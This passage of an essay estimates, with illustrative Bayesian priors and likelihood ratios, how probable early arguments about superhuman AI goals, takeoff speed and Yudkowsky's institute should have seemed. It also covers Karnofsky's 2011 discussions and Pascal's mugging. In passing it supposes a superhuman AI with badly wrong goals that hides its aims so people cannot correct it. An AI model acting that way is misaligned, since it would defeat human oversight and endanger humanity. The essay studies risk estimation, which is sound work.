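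Fixing the markers first is meant to stop a scorer from choosing ones that suit the outcome he already knows. It may help less than hoped. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* reports a 2026 study of 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences, in which those who had registered their plans in advance found their results just as expected as those who had not. But the researchers were rating their own surprise, which is a different matter from choosing markers.

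Nobody seems to have tried the whole procedure. Garfinkel chose his examples because they were unflattering, and the volunteers who marked Kurzweil's predictions had to know the outcomes to mark them. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* comes closest. It covers a single collection of the debate, to avoid cherry-picking, and scores both men, so that each provides a baseline for the other. But its one scorer knew who had written what and how AI had developed, and skimmed parts of the collection. A blind version in which five scorers each spent an hour on each of 40 short texts would take about 200 hours of reading.

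## What probability was a careful observer justified in holding?

Nobody has run a blind scoring, so a careful observer's probability has to come from judgments like those in the tables above. Putting these judgments into Bayes' rule doesn't make them more accurate, but it shows which ones matter. The main example is the goals claim as of the end of 2009, which is about what a superhuman machine would do if somebody built one. All the priors and ratios are illustrative.

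### The goals claim at the end of 2009

The observer starts with a prior of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio for each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | Ratio | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Grandiosity | 0.5 | Claims of ability up to 2004 that far outran the results |
| Failed forecasts | 0.6 | Missed dates for AI, and no sign of nanotechnology |
| Mechanism | 3 | Steps that a reader could examine one at a time |
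| Engagement with critics | 2 | Prompt replies to Hibbard and a disowned early theory |
| Academic support | 2 | Bostrom, Omohundro and the Oxford book |
| Specialists' doubt | 0.5 | The AAAI panel's scepticism |

0.5 × 0.6 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 1.8

The favourable evidence multiplies the odds by 12 and the unfavourable evidence multiplies them by 0.15, so the two mostly cancel out. The odds become 1.8 to 99, a probability of about 1.8%.

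Several of these ratios are debatable. The ratios for grandiosity and failed forecasts seem too low, because boasts about programming and missed dates are weak evidence about what goals a machine would have. Raising both to 0.8 would bring the result to 3.7%. Using the earlier table's less rounded figures for academic support and doubt, 1.8 and 0.7, would give 2.2%.

### Choosing a prior

Changing the prior has a much larger effect.

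| Prior | Prior odds | Probability after the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 1.8% |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 8.7% |

One way to choose a prior is to count false alarms. Under Laplace's rule of succession, if none of *n* similar predictions came true, the chance that the next one will is 1 in (*n* + 2). A prior of 5% then corresponds to 18 false alarms, 1% to 98 and 0.1% to 998. An observer who counts every prophecy of the end of the world will easily reach a thousand, but one who counts only warnings about a particular technology, from people who explained how it would go wrong, may struggle to find twenty.

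Neither count fits the goals claim well. The claim is about how a certain kind of machine would behave, whereas a failed prophecy is evidence about when the world will end. Also, nobody would be alive to count a warning of human extinction that came true, so the number of successes would be zero even if such warnings were often sound. Both points favour a prior above 0.1%.

Karnofsky discussed the same difficulty for charities in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). His example of a prior that works came from BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers by readers' reviews. The site in effect gives each beer ten imaginary reviews at the average score of 3.66, so a beer with five reviews of 5 stars rates only about 4.1. He could find no formal reason for choosing ten rather than one or a hundred, and he believed that an earlier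 change to the number had transformed the rankings. The site knew its average score, but nobody knows the average accuracy of warnings about new technology, or which warnings to include in that average.

The philosopher David Thorstad raises a related objection in Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)*. He criticizes what he calls the "nontrivial probability gambit", in which people who cannot show that a claim is likely say that it surely deserves 1%, then argue that 1% is enough when the stakes are so high. An observer who starts at 1% because it sounds cautious makes much the same move. The observer needs a reason for the figure, and a count of past false alarms is a poor reason but better than none.

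### Why reasonable people differed

People who examined the argument together could still disagree widely. In May 2011 Karnofsky discussed the institute by telephone with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped build Skype and who supported the institute's work. They continued the argument by email into June and edited the transcript together (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Tallinn put the chance of people dying in an AI disaster in "double digits". He thought intelligence was obviously explosive because human intelligence had transformed the planet within 100,000 years, killing off many species as a side effect.

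Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was also on the call. He thought the institute's ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they most likely would not apply to what actually happened. Karnofsky compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before anyone had built a computer.

Much of this disagreement is about the prior. Tallinn compared AI with the arrival of a more intelligent species, which has gone badly for other species. Amodei and Karnofsky compared the institute's theory with other detailed theories about technology that didn't yet exist, which seldom turn out to be right. An observer could reasonably start from either comparison. But Tallinn's already includes part of the argument about resources, so an observer who starts there should lower the 3 for mechanism to avoid counting that part twice.

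The emails did help, and Tallinn admitted that Karnofsky had raised a scenario he had never considered, in which people find a new method of prediction and build a machine that makes superhuman predictions without rewriting itself. Both thought such a machine would be dangerous because of what its owners might do with it, but they still disagreed about whether the institute's work would matter. Karnofsky said he would change his mind if somebody persuaded him on the details, or if enough people who ought to know more than him agreed.

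### Evidence that overlaps

The first calculation treats the six ratios as independent, but they aren't. Grandiosity and failed forecasts both came from overconfidence. Omohundro's paper counts towards both the mechanism and academic support, and Yudkowsky's replies to Hibbard were good partly because the argument behind them was good. A simple correction is to keep the strongest ratio in each group and move the others towards 1. The ratio for failed forecasts then rises from 0.6 to 0.8, while those for engagement and academic support each fall from 2 to 1.5. The panel's doubts had a separate origin, so their ratio stays at 0.5.

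0.5 × 0.8 × 3 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.35

A prior of 1% now gives a probability of 1.3%. The probability falls because the favourable evidence overlapped more than the unfavourable evidence. If each group counted as a single piece of evidence, the product of the likelihood ratios would be 0.75 and the probability about 0.75%. Correcting for overlap is therefore worthwhile, but it matters much less than whether the prior is 0.1% or 5%.

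### The other claims and the earlier dates

The next table gives the same kind of estimate for all four claims. Each cell shows the combined ratio and the resulting probability, without the correction for overlap. The speed and goals rows assume that somebody builds a machine of at least human ability.

| Claim | Prior | End of 2001 | End of 2005 | End of 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 33% | 1.5 → 43% | 1.4 → 41% | 1.3 → 39% |
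| Speed | 5% | 1.0 → 5% | 0.8 → 4% | 0.7 → 4% |
| Goals | 1% | 0.8 → 0.8% | 1.2 → 1.2% | 1.8 → 1.8% |
| Institute | 0.5% | 0.3 → 0.2% | 0.08 → 0.04% | 0.08 → 0.04% |

The possibility claim should have seemed almost as probable after the early predicted dates passed without result. It rests on the growth of computing power and the fact that brains are physical, and those dates covered only the first few years of a century.

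Yudkowsky's detailed defence of the speed claim in 2008 made the claim more probable, and might deserve a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The AAAI panel and the record of related forecasts, with ratios of 0.7 each, together lowered its probability by more.

Only the goals claim became more probable. At the end of 2001, the observer might have used likelihood ratios of 0.6 for grandiosity, 0.9 for dates that kept moving, 1.3 for a sketchy mechanism and 1.2 for open admissions of doubt. By 2005, the ratios could be 0.5 for grandiosity, 0.8 for missed dates, 1.3 for mechanism, 1.5 for the replies to Hibbard and 1.5 for Bostrom's papers. Most of the later gain came from Omohundro's paper and Yudkowsky's chapter, which supplied the steps missing from the argument.

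For the institute claim, a prior of 0.5% is generous to a group of a few people. Karnofsky later warned that people judging a new organization tend to compare it with organizations they have heard of, which are mostly the ones that succeeded. Overlap between pieces of evidence matters more here because nearly all of them point the same way. Keeping only the strongest likelihood ratio against the claim at the end of 2009, say 0.3 for grandiosity, would leave its probability at 0.15% instead of 0.04%, and the observer should have thought it very unlikely at either figure.

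### An observer who checks the argument

An observer who worked through the argument could replace some of the evidence about its authors with his own judgment of its steps, since who made the argument is no longer evidence about the steps he has checked. How much this should change his probability depends on how easily bad arguments convince him. If 80% of sound arguments of this kind convince him and 8% of unsound ones do, being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 10. He might keep a ratio of 0.8 for the authors' record, because he could not check every step, and 0.7 for the specialists, who might have known of something he had missed. Multiplying the three ratios gives 5.6, which raises a prior of 1% to about 5.4% and a prior of 5% to about 23%.

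If unsound arguments instead convince him half as often as sound ones, his ratio is only 2. That is less than the 3 he had already allowed for the mechanism, so being persuaded by the reading gives him no reason to change his estimate. A careful reader might also have noticed that Omohundro assumed the machine would be an agent. If he thought this gap serious enough to set the ratio for the argument at 0.5, he would end at about 0.3%.

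No amount of private checking could reasonably have made a careful observer nearly certain. Going from 1% to 50% takes a likelihood ratio of 99, which he could claim only if unsound arguments fooled him less than about once in a hundred times. Few people have tested how often they are fooled by arguments about machines that don't exist, and nobody could have told them whether their judgments were correct.

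The observer could also estimate the steps directly. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people build the most capable machines as agents with long-term goals, a 50% chance that they get the goals badly wrong, and a 20% chance that they cannot correct the mistake in time. Multiplying these gives 5%. The 20% can be higher than the speed claim's 4% because people might also fail to correct the mistake if the machine's rise took many months or if it hid its aims. But a sensible person in 2009 could also have defended estimates of 80%, 70% and 50%, which give 28%, or of 20%, 20% and 5%, which give 0.2%.

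### What was worth doing

Reading further was clearly justified, because the 1.8% rested on doubtful reasoning and a few weeks' work might have tripled it or cut it to a sixth. More reading would hardly have changed a well-established 1.8%, such as the death rate for a common operation. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* recommends more hesitation before acting on a probability that rests on doubtful reasoning than on one of the same size that rests on solid reasoning.

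Modest research was also justified, and even the sceptical panel that Horvitz and Selman chaired had asked for some. Funding a few researchers to study how goals go wrong in ordinary programs would have cost little, and their work would have been useful even if the goals claim was false.

Large donations are harder to justify. The observer could put the chance that AI would destroy humanity this century at no more than about 0.7% (39% × 1.8%). With a world population of 6.8 billion, a $10 million research programme that removed a thousandth of that danger would save about 48,000 lives on average, at about $200 each. But the thousandth is a guess, and so is the assumption that the programme would help. It could also do harm, as Karnofsky thought the institute's might. If it had a 55% chance of lowering the danger and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount, the average saving would fall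 to about 4,800 lives.

The institute was a poor choice for the money, since the case for giving to it also depended on the institute claim. Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that being the only group working on a problem is not a good enough reason to support that group. He suggested that donors who cared about preventing human extinction put their money in a fund labelled for that purpose and wait for a better organization. A donor in 2009 could have done this or supported Bostrom's institute at Oxford.

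### Was even a tiny chance enough?

Some supporters of the institute thought the exact probability hardly mattered. Karnofsky had met many people who argued that saving the human race was so valuable that any imaginable chance of success made it the best cause. On this reasoning, a one in a billion chance of saving 6.8 billion people is worth about as much as saving seven lives, and a larger benefit can make up for any decrease in probability.

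Yudkowsky had described the problem with such reasoning in October 2007. In *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger threatens to use magic powers to kill 3^^^^3 people unless he is given five dollars. That number is vastly larger than a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion threes. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the chance that he is telling the truth isn't small enough to offset so large a number, so anyone who simply multiplies the two has to pay. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than hand over the money, and admitted that he had no satisfactory solution.

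Karnofsky proposed one in 2011, using a formula that Amodei worked out for him. Suppose that the value of the things a person might do averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Somebody then claims that one action is worth X, but on such weak grounds that the error also has a standard deviation of X. Bayes' rule weights each figure by the inverse of its variance, so the prior gets a weight of 1 and the claim a weight of 1/X². The adjusted value is

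X ÷ (X² + 1)

An ungrounded claim should count for less the more extravagant it is. After the adjustment, a claimed value of 1 falls to 0.5, a value of 10 to about 0.1, and a value of 1,000 to 0.001.

The result assumes that value follows a bell curve and that the error in an estimate grows as fast as the claim. A bell curve gives a value ten standard deviations above the average a chance of less than one in 10²³, so the formula practically rules out extraordinary opportunities in advance. Karnofsky noted that the same method works on logarithms, which allow for a few very valuable actions. Suppose the prior has a standard deviation of 1 in natural logarithms and the error stays fixed at 2. A claim of 1,000 times the typical value then shrinks to about 4 times, and a claim of a million times shrinks to about 16, so larger claims are heavily discounted but still count for more than smaller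 ones.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead had already pressed Karnofsky on this in the comments on GiveWell's 2010 post. A single vote in an American swing state has perhaps a one in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet nobody thinks voters are falling for a mugging. Karnofsky agreed that a small probability alone was not the problem. He would pay to avert a one in a billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figures. He used "mugging" for cases where he had no real sense of the probability, only a story and huge stakes.

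He put the institute's chance of success in that category, but conceded that anyone confident it was above 0.01% would reach different conclusions. The observer's estimate of 0.04% is above that threshold, but starting with a prior of 0.1% instead of 0.5% would lower it to about 0.008%, which is below the threshold. A donor who relied on the estimate would have been relying on a prior he could barely defend.

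### Yudkowsky and Karnofsky agreed

Yudkowsky did not defend his work by appealing to a tiny probability of a huge payoff. According to *[SEQ RERUN] The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, a later summary, his post of March 2009 argued that a big prize does not make a gamble foolish, because it does not make the probability small. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* he wrote that anyone who plans his life around a one in 10,000 chance of a huge payoff is "almost certainly doomed in practice". He made an exception for people who have underestimated the chance. His example was Leo Szilard's attempt to interest Enrico Fermi in nuclear chain reactions. Fermi called them a remote possibility, but when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, he said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if people may die of it.

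In his 2012 review, Karnofsky noted that he and the institute's best-known people both rejected the "even a tiny chance" argument. They disagreed about how likely the danger was and whether the institute could reduce it.

Yudkowsky sometimes encouraged the mistake by how he put things. The LessWrong post *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)* quotes him telling Baez, who wrote the crackpot index, that even a large chance of saving some of Earth's species was almost impossible to weigh against "tiny probabilities" of changing something far bigger. *People neglect small probability events* records that Baez considered whether a gift to the institute might do more good on average despite its lower chance of success, and explained why he would not simply give on those grounds.

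### Compared with what others believed

Around 2011 Finin and Rohrer both put the probability of extinction from badly made AI below 1%, so the observer's 0.7% would not have looked strange to AI researchers. An observer who checked the argument and was convinced would have reached about 2%, still well below Tallinn's double-digit estimate.

Yudkowsky said in an online argument with the novelist Greg Egan that the chance of badly made AI wiping out humanity was easily more than 10%. He said that if somebody could show it was under 1%, he would drop the subject and work on neglected dangers such as nanotechnology. By that rule, the observer's 0.7% was too low to make AI the best use of the next researcher or dollar. With a prior of 5%, the observer's figure would have been about 3.4%, well above 1%.

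The observer could also check how reliable Yudkowsky's probability estimates were. In 1999, according to *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, he put the chance that nanotechnology would wipe out humanity above 70% and expected the catastrophe between 2003 and 2015. By the end of 2009, more than half of that period had passed, and nobody had built the machines that were supposed to cause the catastrophe.
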